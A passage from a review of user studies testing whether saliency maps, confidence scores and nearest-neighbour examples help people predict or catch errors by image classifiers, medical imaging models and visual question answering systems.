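| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Agreement is the share of the ten replies that matched the most common one. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8 per cent of the time. Measuring agreement requires neither access to the model's internals nor labelled examples, but it takes ten times as much computation as a single answer. It also cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time.

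One of their counting examples shows how repeated answers can reveal an error that is not apparent from the map or the probability. For a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA-1.5's attention formed three separate clusters, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 92 per cent. When models answer questions like this repeatedly, they often switch between two numbers, and the disagreement lowers the score.

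The classifier in the last row did best on two of the three models, but it must be trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and its performance may vary. For PaliGemma on LLaVA-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions, its AUROC is 0.738 in one paper and 0.834 in the other. The weak result for the answer's probability doesn't generalise. On VQA v2, a standard set of questions about everyday scenes, the probability reached an AUROC of 0.892 for both PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL.

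Mann and colleagues also found that attention contains more information about errors than its shape does. They trained a classifier on the complete attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, or 18,432 numbers per answer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.725. The maps therefore differ somewhat between right and wrong answers, as they do in the data of Alzahrani and colleagues. But the classifier used labels and all the layers at once to find this difference, and a person looking at one heatmap has neither.

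### What the measurements leave out

None of these measurements involved viewers. People may spot fewer errors than the maps allow, for instance if they take well-placed heat as proof that the answer is right. They may also spot more than enrichment or entropy would predict, because they can compare the heat with the picture, the question and what they know about the subject. For example, a radiologist might be suspicious of heat in a part of the lung where the disease rarely occurs, but Chapagai and colleagues did not ask radiologists to use their maps.

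The evidence on vision-language models is also almost entirely about attention weights. Gradient-based maps of the same models would show which image patches affect the answer's score, and they could separate right from wrong answers even where attention doesn't. Different methods can produce different maps from the same network. For DenseNet-121, the enrichment of LIME maps correlated only weakly with that of Grad-CAM and SHAP maps (0.063 to 0.454), so a result for one kind of map may not hold for another.

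## Experiments in which people predict what an image classifier will do

Even if saliency maps contain some information about errors, people may not be able to use it. Researchers often test whether they can by asking participants to predict a classifier's behaviour, reasoning that people who understand a system should be able to anticipate what it will do.

### Learning from a dozen examples

In a 2020 experiment, Alqaraawi and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16 to recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a public set of photographs, and made saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures.

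Before each prediction, participants could study 12 similar pictures from the training set. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of them, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Beside each example, participants saw a map, a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores, both, or neither, depending on their group. Everyone earned 50 pence for each correct prediction.

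People who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for people who did not (p = 0.045). This is less than one extra correct prediction per person over 14 pictures. The bar charts made no reliable difference to accuracy (p = 0.169), with or without maps. Neither aid changed how confident people were in their predictions.

A score of 60.7 per cent is also only slightly better than always expecting the network to be wrong. It was right about six of the 14 pictures, so that strategy would have scored 57 per cent. Participants expected the network to be right 67.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 42.9 per cent it achieved. Across all four groups, they correctly predicted 79.4 per cent of its correct detections, 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses.

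In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures for how often people predicted errors, 49.2 per cent for false alarms and 43.8 per cent for misses, but these seem to describe only the people with maps. If so, the averages imply that people without maps predicted about 45 per cent of false alarms and 30 per cent of misses, and that both groups predicted about 79 per cent of correct detections. The maps would then have improved discrimination, because they helped people anticipate errors without making them doubt correct outputs.

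This is the most favourable reading of the experiment, and it depends on only eight errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about each kind of outcome separately. They did not fully balance the order of the pictures, and they included no pictures for which the network correctly reported that the animal was absent.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When asked which features the network was sensitive to, people with maps mostly named things with a definite location on or near the animal, such as its legs, tail or outline. These made up 83.9 per cent of the features they mentioned, compared with 54.6 per cent for people without maps, who more often mentioned the background or colour.

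Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why noticing these features did little to improve predictions. A map may show that a horse's legs mattered in one picture, but not how far the score would fall if the legs were hidden or seen from another angle. Brightness, contrast and blur can also affect the output, but a map can't highlight them because they have no particular location, and a vivid map may distract people from them. When the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little, so it did not show what was lacking. The researchers therefore call the help limited and recommend combining maps with measures of how strongly a feature affects the network across many pictures.

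### People expect the classifier to agree with them

The participants may be optimistic because they assume a classifier will give the same label they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues call this belief projection in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. They tested it in 2021 with 631 people and ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet's large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

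Each participant saw 150 photographs and predicted which of two labels the classifier would give each one. The classifier mislabelled 100 of them. Some participants also saw a saliency map of each photograph. To make the maps, the researchers hid random parts of the photograph and recorded the probability the classifier still assigned to its label. For example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole", and the map gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building. Someone who saw this map might suspect that the classifier had not chosen "barn".

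The table compares 76 people who saw only the photograph and the two labels with 66 who also saw maps and four helpful example pictures. The values in the last two columns are approximate because they were calculated by applying the signal detection formulas to the group averages. A lower *c* means people were more willing to expect an error.

| | Right labels predicted | Wrong labels predicted | *d′* | *c* |
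|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Maps and examples | 78.9% | 44.0% | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The explanations raised people's overall accuracy from 49.8 to 55.0 per cent, mainly by making them more likely to expect an error. Their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones barely changed. Expecting more errors helped because two thirds of the labels were wrong. If 80 per cent of the labels had been right, the same behaviour would have lowered accuracy from about 75 to 72 per cent.

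This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the maps from that of the examples, so Yang and colleagues also compared all the conditions with maps to all those without, adjusting for how familiar the categories were and how accurate the classifier was on them. They estimated that maps multiplied the odds that a person would expect an error by about 1.5 when the classifier was wrong and by about 1.75 when it was right. These estimates give no sign that the maps helped people tell right labels from wrong ones.

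The effect of familiarity supports the idea of belief projection. Seven raters scored the familiarity of each pair of categories by how easily they could tell the two apart. The more familiar the pair, the better people predicted the classifier's correct labels and the worse they predicted its errors, as would be expected if they were naming the object themselves. Maps weakened both relationships, so they made people more open to the possibility of error on easy pictures, where they would otherwise have expected it least.

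Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested saliency maps and examples with standard photographs and natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Both helped people catch the classifier's errors, and maps helped more. When people saw both, the benefits did not add together. People may have caught more errors only because they were more suspicious of the classifier.

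*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people begin by expecting the classifier to agree with them, then compare its saliency map with the explanation they would have given themselves. The less the two resemble each other, the less they expect the classifier to agree. In the accompanying experiment, which included 41 people in a control condition, people predicted a classifier's labels for 89 images, some of them natural adversarial images. If the theory is right, maps will help people detect errors only when the maps for wrong answers look stranger to them than the maps for right ones. In the chest radiographs that Chapagai and colleagues examined, the maps usually looked plausible for both right and wrong answers.

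### Doctors predicting a diagnosis

Most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of the pictures, but *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested seven radiology residents and a medical student. The participants predicted whether a network called AlbuNet would report a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. For each X-ray, they gave their own diagnosis, then studied four examples with maps, and then saw a map of the X-ray they were judging. The network was right about four of the eight X-rays, and participants correctly predicted its diagnosis for six on average.

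Nobody made these predictions without maps, so the experiment can't show whether the maps helped. The maps also revealed the network's answer much more directly than most saliency maps do. AlbuNet estimates the probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, then bases its diagnosis on the number of pixels with a high probability. The maps displayed those probabilities, so a participant could have predicted the diagnosis by checking for a bright patch.

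In another part of the experiment, the doctors saw the network's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the network for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. In 16 of those 25 cases, one reason they gave was that they agreed with the diagnosis. This suggests that the doctors often made the same mistake as the network, and that a plausible map would then only have reinforced it.

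### Which kind of map works best

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME. They analysed results from 166 people, most of them graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw only one kind of map. The classifier was again ResNet-50, and the pictures came from 12 ImageNet categories. For each category, participants studied three pictures with their maps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that category, and then predicted which of six further pictures it would label correctly.

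| | Wrong predictions | Average error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 37% | 18.1 points |
| Guided backpropagation | 39% | 20.3 points |
| LIME | 40% | 21.3 points |

People with Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy better than either of the other groups. They also predicted individual outcomes better than people with LIME, but their advantage over people with guided backpropagation was not reliable. The differences were small. Each person made predictions for 72 pictures, so a difference of three percentage points is about two pictures.

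The experiment shows that Grad-CAM has a small advantage over LIME, but there was no group without maps, so it is unclear whether any of the maps helped. A participant who expected every label to be right would have been correct as often as the classifier was, and people may also have based their predictions on how difficult the pictures looked.

Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. People were as satisfied with guided backpropagation as with Grad-CAM, even though the randomisation test showed that guided backpropagation's maps depend very little on the network's upper layers. Developers therefore can't use satisfaction ratings to tell whether a map helps people predict a classifier's behaviour.

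Mathematical measures of map quality weren't a good substitute for testing people. Guided backpropagation had the best values on four of Kares and colleagues' seven measures, but people performed better with Grad-CAM. With both methods, people estimated the classifier's accuracy better for categories where more of the heat fell inside a box drawn around the object. For other measures, the relationship was the opposite of what the researchers expected. For example, people's estimates were worse when LIME maps scored higher on one test of faithfulness to the model. The experiment used only 12 categories, so some of these relationships may come from the particular pictures chosen.

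### Guessing the label when people know it is wrong

Belief projection should matter less if people know in advance that the classifier has made a mistake. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, gave online workers a picture and its correct label, told them that an algorithm had misidentified the picture, and asked them to pick the algorithm's answer from a list that also included four random ImageNet categories. The workers had to predict the algorithm's output but did not have to judge whether it was wrong.

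The classifier was 78.67 per cent accurate on ImageNet. Workers in the map condition saw five maps of each picture at once. One came from Grad-CAM and another from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the picture. The other three blacked out all but the most important 20, 40 or 50 per cent of the picture.

In the first of two experiments, people chose the right option 73 per cent of the time with saliency maps and 81 per cent without. The two conditions used different pictures, and most of the workers took part in both. The second experiment was better controlled. It used the same 200 new pictures in both conditions and separate groups of people, 42 with maps and 63 without. The maps again lowered accuracy, from 73 to 63 per cent.

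Shen and Huang had also sorted the misclassified pictures by the apparent cause of the error. The table gives the results of the second experiment.

| Apparent cause of the error | Pictures | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| It confused two classes that look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
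| It relied on the background or scene | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| ImageNet's own label may be wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Most of the drop in accuracy with maps came from classes that look alike. Accuracy also fell for background errors, and each decrease was statistically significant in both experiments. When the classifier had used only part of the object or labelled a different object, people did slightly better with maps in both experiments, but none of these differences was significant.

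The result for background errors is surprising, because a saliency map should make these mistakes easy to see. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture of a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain in it. Heat on the bathroom rather than on a curtain should have been a useful clue.

The design of the task may explain part of this. With four random alternatives, a person could often choose "shower curtain" by recognising a bathroom, and maps that black out at least half of the picture may hide the bathroom. Lookalike classes could have the same problem, since the uncovered picture may already show which of the five options the object most resembles. Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may not represent the network well enough, that heatmaps may be a poor format for people, or that the methods may work badly when the classifier fails. They also acknowledge that showing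 five maps together could have made each one less useful.

### Where the classifier looks and what it sees there

The cause of an error also mattered in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Colin, Fel and colleagues used the same prediction task for three classifiers, each representing a different reason for wanting an explanation. One had learned to rely on the background to tell huskies from wolves, and the aim was to discover this bias. Another sorted leaves into types that most people don't know, so the aim was to learn its strategy. The third had to distinguish easily confused ImageNet classes, such as kit fox and red fox, and the aim was to understand its failures.

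In the training phase, participants saw pictures with the classifier's labels and a saliency map for each. In the test phase, they saw new pictures without maps and predicted the labels the classifier would give. Comparison participants had the same training without maps. As in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, people had to learn something from the maps that applied to new pictures.

Colin and colleagues measured the benefit as a ratio, which they call utility:

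$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{share predicted correctly after training with maps}}{\text{share predicted correctly after training without maps}}$$

If people correctly predict 75 per cent of the labels after training with maps and 60 per cent without, the utility is 1.25. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference, and a lower value means they made people's predictions less accurate. Alqaraawi and colleagues' result corresponds to a utility of 1.10. Because the measure uses overall accuracy, it does not show whether people got better at predicting the classifier's right answers or its wrong ones.

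Maps improved people's predictions for the biased classifier and the leaf classifier, but not for the easily confused ImageNet classes. The benefit also depended on the kind of map. Grad-CAM, for instance, improved predictions for only one of the three classifiers. Measures of how faithfully a map reflects the model did not predict how useful the map was to people.

Saliency maps that highlight snow can show people that the husky and wolf classifier labels pictures with snow as "wolf", a rule they can apply to new pictures. By contrast, participants did not know the leaf classifier's categories beforehand. They could learn from a map which part of the leaf to examine, and then from the labels which shapes or patterns went with each type. This made them better at predicting the classifier's output, but not necessarily at finding errors.

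Colin and colleagues argue that saliency maps failed in the ImageNet scenario because they show which part of an image a classifier uses, but not which features it detects there. If the maps highlight the head for both kit foxes and red foxes, a more accurate map of that region would not help people predict which label the classifier will give.

Fel, who also worked on these experiments, concludes in his thesis that saliency maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones. To address this, he considers either training networks to use features that people would use, or giving people explanations of what the network detects in an image as well as which parts of the image it relies on.

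In *Perception Visualization*, Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2021) trained a second network to reconstruct a picture from a classifier's internal features, without changing the classifier. The reconstruction is meant to show people the visual patterns that those features represent. In principle, it could look like a different animal even when a heatmap correctly highlights the animal in the photograph. In their user study, people predicted the classifier's decisions better when they had these reconstructions, which supports the idea that heatmaps leave out information people need.

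Saliency maps show which part of an image a classifier uses but not what it detects there, which accounts for much of the difference between these results. Maps can help when the classifier relies on the wrong part, such as the snow behind a wolf, because the highlighted area then reveals the mistake. They help much less when two classes depend on the same part, such as the faces of two similar foxes. Shen and Huang's background errors are an exception, since maps lowered people's accuracy even though the classifier appeared to be using the wrong part of the picture. People may fail to use what a map reveals if the display hides the context or if the answer is easier to guess from the original photograph.

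## Experiments in which people accept or reject a classifier's answer

A saliency map can make a classifier's answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right. The map for a wrong answer often highlights the main object in the image, so someone who checks only whether the model used the right part of the image will see no reason to reject the answer.

A saliency map can lead people to accept more of a classifier's answers, or reject more, without changing the overall accuracy of their decisions. For example, suppose half the answers are right. If a map leads people to accept ten more of every 100 right answers and ten more of every 100 wrong ones, the gains and losses cancel out.

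### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants whether the labels from a real classifier, ResNet-34, were correct. About half judged ImageNet pictures, and the rest judged pictures from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Before each question, participants read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three sample pictures of it. They then saw the picture they had to judge, its predicted label and the model's confidence score.

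One group on each dataset saw nothing more, which makes it the no-map condition. Each of the other groups also saw one of these aids:

- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map, which marks a small set of pixels chosen to give the label the highest possible score
- a salient object map, made by a separate network that finds the most prominent object in any picture
- the three nearest neighbours, which are the training pictures of the predicted class that ResNet-34 represents most similarly to the picture in question

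The salient object map is a useful control because it contains no information about how ResNet-34 reached its answer. If Grad-CAM helps people by showing which parts of the image the classifier used, it should help them more than this map does.

For each dataset, the researchers used 150 ordinary pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 that it had labelled incorrectly, and 150 adversarial pictures, which they had altered slightly to make it fail. They chose the ordinary pictures so that high confidence was as common among wrong answers as among right ones. People therefore couldn't use the confidence score to spot errors in these pictures, so the experiment tests the visual aids rather than the score. The table gives each group's average accuracy on all three types of picture.

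| Aid, in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so Grad-CAM was not significantly more useful than a map unrelated to the classifier. Nearest neighbours were significantly better than either of those two maps. On Stanford Dogs, extremal perturbation maps and nearest neighbours made people significantly less accurate than the confidence score alone. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, which is higher than any group's score on Stanford Dogs.

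Nguyen and colleagues also report separate results for right and wrong labels on ordinary pictures. The *d′* values are again approximate because they are calculated from the group averages.

| Dataset and aid | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, none | 85.62% | 60.80% | 1.34 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 89.14% | 59.38% | 1.47 |
| ImageNet, extremal perturbation | 86.67% | 60.31% | 1.37 |
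| ImageNet, salient object map | 83.77% | 60.42% | 1.25 |
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 89.28% | 63.33% | 1.58 |
| Dogs, none | 75.14% | 41.71% | 0.47 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 77.85% | 39.47% | 0.50 |
| Dogs, extremal perturbation | 79.03% | 32.48% | 0.35 |
| Dogs, salient object map | 71.17% | 46.18% | 0.46 |
| Dogs, nearest neighbours | 79.56% | 33.01% | 0.39 |

None of the heatmaps helped people reject more wrong labels on ImageNet. On the dog images, people with extremal perturbation maps accepted about four more of every 100 right labels than people without a visual aid, but also nine more of every 100 wrong ones. They relied too much on the classifier and were slightly worse at telling right labels from wrong ones (measured by *d′*). Grad-CAM had a weaker effect in the same direction and left *d′* almost unchanged.

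The same problem appeared with the adversarial dog images. Going by the published averages, people rejected about 68 per cent of the wrong labels with the confidence score alone, 65 per cent with Grad-CAM, 59 per cent with extremal perturbation and 58 per cent with nearest neighbours. The heatmaps often covered a broad region of the dog's body without picking out any feature that distinguished the breed.

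Nearest neighbours worked better on ImageNet because people could compare them with the picture. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee eater "lorikeet". The three nearest neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked, while the Grad-CAM map only highlighted the bird. On the dog images, the neighbours often came from a breed that looked almost identical to the true one, and lay people couldn't see the difference.

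### How the model did alone

Nguyen and colleagues represented the model alone with a rule that accepts a label if the confidence score is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. They also estimated how everyone would have done on the full datasets, which contain far fewer errors than the experiment did and no adversarial pictures.

On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79 per cent of the time. People with the confidence score alone reached 84.79 per cent, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77 per cent, the study's most favourable result for maps. However, people with the salient object map also beat the rule by about six points or more, so some of the benefit does not depend on information about the classifier. The gain over the confidence score alone came mostly from accepting more correct answers, particularly those with high confidence scores.

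On Stanford Dogs, the rule scored 81.14 per cent, better than people with the confidence score alone or with any heatmap. Only people shown nearest neighbours did better, at 82.88 per cent. In the experiment itself, where most of the classifier's labels were wrong, nearest neighbours had significantly lowered accuracy. They made people more willing to agree with the classifier, which lowers accuracy when errors are common but raises it when they are rare.

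Some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Among the medium-difficulty ImageNet pictures misjudged by people who were shown nearest neighbours, about 63 per cent had debatable official labels. Saliency maps that located the object more accurately didn't reliably lead to better decisions. For correctly labelled pictures, the correlation between people's accuracy and how well a map located the object was never above 0.22.

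Nguyen and colleagues gave the same task on ImageNet to 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The five with Grad-CAM averaged 68.00 per cent accuracy, and the six with nearest neighbours averaged 76.67 per cent. The comparison favours nearest neighbours, but the groups were tiny. No expert worked without a visual aid, so the experiment doesn't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt.

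### Judging a prediction from its map alone

A person who can read the label may judge it without using the map. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) prevented this by hiding the class names. It reports 19 studies with 50 online workers each, using ImageNet pictures and bird species that most people can't identify. Two of the four types of explanation, all of which came from real models, were heatmaps from Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet is a classifier that scores each class by adding up evidence from small patches of the image, and its heatmap shows the evidence that was added up.

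In the agreement task, people saw a picture with one unnamed prediction and its explanation, and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. The *d′* values are again rough estimates from the averages.

| Pictures and heatmap | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
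| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

The other two types of explanation match parts of the image to stored patches of training images, called prototypes. For the bird images, people believed 53.6 per cent of wrong predictions with one type and 62.8 per cent with the other. The average across all the methods was about 60 per cent. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations encourage people to trust wrong predictions as well as right ones.

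The experiment doesn't show that the explanations caused this trust, because nobody did the task without them. Kim and colleagues compared the results with chance, reasoning that people who saw neither a class name nor an explanation would have nothing relevant to judge. That comparison can show whether a map contains usable information, but people may say "correct" more than half the time even without a map. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people given only a confidence score accepted 58 per cent of the wrong labels on ordinary dog pictures. Much of the belief in wrong predictions could therefore have causes other than the maps.

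Beating chance also doesn't show that saliency maps are useful in practice, because someone could score well above chance from the maps alone and still gain nothing from them once the label is visible.

The distinction task avoids part of the problem by making people choose which of four possible classes they think is correct for the same picture. The classes were unnamed, and each was shown with its own map. Random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM on the bird images, people chose correctly in 71.2 per cent of cases when the model's own answer was right, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2 and 30.0 per cent.

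Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four classes the model had chosen. When the model misclassified a bird, people identified its answer 53.6 per cent of the time, about twice as often as they identified the correct class. The Grad-CAM maps gave them some idea of which class the model had chosen but almost no idea of whether that class was correct. People who relied on the maps would therefore tend to repeat the model's mistakes.

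Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts too finely and for hiding the similarity values that prototype models use. These objections mainly affect the prototype results, not the heatmap results.

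### Doctors grading eye disease

Lay people may be poor judges of a map because, unlike doctors, they don't know what it should highlight. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested ten ophthalmologists on 1,796 photographs of the retina. The doctors graded diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, on a five-step scale. They worked either without help, with a chart of a real model's scores for each grade, or with both the chart and an Integrated Gradients heatmap.

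This design separates the map's effect from that of the model's answer. The table shows how often doctors recognised moderate or worse disease, and how often they correctly ruled it out. *d′* measures how well they distinguished patients with moderate or worse disease from those without it, not how well they distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

| | Disease recognised | Disease correctly ruled out | Approximate *d′* |
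|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% | 96.6% | 2.65 |
| Model's grades | 87.5% | 96.1% | 2.91 |
| Model's grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% | 2.91 |

The grades alone account for 8.1 of the 9.3 percentage points gained in recognising disease. Adding the heatmap brought another 1.2 points but made doctors slightly worse at ruling disease out. The confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure that this small change is real. If it is, the heatmap made doctors more willing to report disease without making them better at telling who had it.

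The harm was clearer on the five-step grading scale. When doctors saw the model's grades and heatmaps, they became more accurate for patients who had retinopathy (p < 0.001) and less accurate for those who did not (p = 0.006). On this scale, any wrong grade for a patient without retinopathy is a false positive.

A heatmap could encourage this by drawing attention to harmless details. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), a study with six ophthalmologists, used a version of BagNet that draws boxes around the regions with the most evidence for retinopathy. The researchers warned the doctors that some boxes might contain healthy tissue, because the model also drew them on healthy eyes it had misclassified as diseased.

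The best evidence for the heatmaps comes from patients who had the disease. Their results appear in another abstract of the same experiment, Taly, Joseph and colleagues' *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (2019), which covers nine of the doctors and a slightly different number of images. Doctors chose the right grade for these patients 47.5 per cent of the time unaided, 56.9 per cent with the model's grades, and 61.5 per cent with both grades and heatmaps, compared with 57.5 per cent for the model alone.

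Taly and colleagues found that the heatmaps helped most when the image was poor, when the model was uncertain about a patient with some disease, and when advanced disease had signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. This is plausible, since a doctor who overlooks a scar can recognise it once the map highlights it. For most cases, though, grades with heatmaps were only as effective as grades alone. The gain was also limited to patients with disease, so some of it may reflect the same readiness to report disease that led to errors in healthy patients.

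The model's scores can help doctors even when its top-scoring answer is wrong. Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, describe a patient with moderate retinopathy whom two of three unaided doctors had judged healthy. The model also scored "no retinopathy" highest, but the chart of its scores showed some evidence for moderate disease. All three doctors who saw the chart without a heatmap gave the correct grade. Sayres and Krause suggest that the lower score for moderate disease may have prompted the doctors to look more carefully. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the scores help in this way.

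The benefit also depended on expertise. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*, unaided general ophthalmologists were 46.3 per cent accurate, retina specialists 62.3 per cent and the model 57.9 per cent. With assistance, the general ophthalmologists only matched the model, while the specialists began to outperform it. The general ophthalmologists could have improved simply by following the model, but the specialists could outperform it only by rejecting some of its mistakes.

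### Whether the map or the answer helps

In Sayres and colleagues' study, doctors with a model and its saliency maps recognised more disease than doctors working alone. This is a good reason for a hospital to consider using the model, but it isn't evidence that the maps help anyone detect the model's failures. To test that, researchers have to compare how well people detect failures when they see the answer and the map with how well they do when they see only the answer.

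In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans, first without AI and then with a real model's prediction and explanation. The model was 88.0 per cent accurate, so surgeons who are usually less accurate than that could improve by copying its answers without looking at a map. The researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it did well on computed measures of how truthfully it explained the model, but a truthful explanation of a wrong prediction can still lead a surgeon to accept that prediction.

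Showing doctors the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis can also help separate the effects of the two. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), participants judged a plain radiograph, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. When the AI was right, participants were significantly more accurate after seeing its diagnosis than they had been with the plain image (p = 0.007). The heatmap they had already seen may have contributed to this gain, but a reliable improvement over the plain image appeared once they also saw the diagnosis. The diagnosis could also mislead them, since the AI was wrong about one patient with disease despite reporting 99.3 per cent confidence.

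Other designs cannot separate the effect of a heatmap from the effect of the classifier's answer. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), six intensive care doctors looked for pneumothorax (air around the lungs) on chest radiographs, first unaided and then with the software's heatmaps. A heatmap that marks a suspected pneumothorax also shows that the software suspects one, so an improvement in the second reading could come from the marked location or from the answer itself. The doctors had also studied each radiograph once before, and a second look may help even without AI.

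Wider research suggests that the improvement comes mainly from seeing the AI's answer. Müller cites a 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that people given explanations did better than people working without AI, but no better than people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation. Only two or three of the reviewed studies involved image classification, so the review does not settle the question for saliency maps.

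In some individual cases, a map seems to help. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) compared clinicians who saw an AI's predictions of genetic syndromes with others who also saw explanations, including saliency maps. For a patient with Noonan syndrome, whom the AI had diagnosed correctly, the group with explanations improved more and became more confident. A medical expert suggested that the map had drawn attention to the downward slant of the patient's eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The researchers selected this image because the groups differed strongly on it, so the result illustrates how a map might help but can't be used to estimate the usual effect.

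In that case, the map pointed to a sign that clinicians could check for themselves. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026) found such help less useful when the highlighted anatomy was already obvious. They gave saliency maps the lowest average score of the explanations they rated, and some complained that the maps emphasised clear boundaries over the neighbouring areas where surgery is most dangerous. These are opinions about usefulness, not measurements of performance, but a map that highlights what a surgeon can already see offers little help in deciding whether the model is wrong about the rest of the image.

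## Experiments with visual question answering

If a VQA model outputs "red" when asked the color of a yellow umbrella, a viewer can notice the mistake without a heatmap. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore hid the answer when they tested failure prediction, and later researchers did the same. Hiding the answer is a good way to test whether a map helps people predict failures, although in ordinary use people usually see the answer first.

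### Learning from experience with the model

The first version of the study, *It Takes Two to Tango*, began by measuring what people expect from a VQA model they know nothing about. The model, published in 2016, scored 62.2 per cent on a standard test, compared with 83.3 per cent for people. Eighty-eight people made predictions about 1,000 pairs of pictures and questions. They expected the model to succeed 75.46 per cent of the time, but it succeeded 61.52 per cent of the time. Their predictions were correct 59.88 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success.

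These figures imply that people expected success on about 79 per cent of the questions the model got right and about 70 per cent of those it got wrong. That gives a *d′* of roughly 0.27, so they could hardly tell the two apart. They often expected the model to count correctly, though VQA models of the time counted badly.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then tested whether experience or explanations would help. They collected 28,000 responses from 280 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw one of seven questions, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?", with 100 different pictures, the first 50 for training and the rest for testing. During training, some people received feedback after every prediction. In failure prediction, they learned whether the model had been right, and in output prediction, they learned what it had answered.

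| | Failure prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 58.29% | 31.43% |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

The fixed guess is "correct" for failure prediction and the model's most common answer to each question for output prediction. Feedback raised people's accuracy by 13.09 percentage points on failure prediction and 29.84 on output prediction.

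In output prediction, people learned patterns in the model's answers. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and it answered "What time is it?" with words such as "daytime" instead of a clock time. People also learned to use the pictures, since they did much better than someone who always gave the most common answer. For example, they noticed that the model based its counts on the rough layout of a scene.

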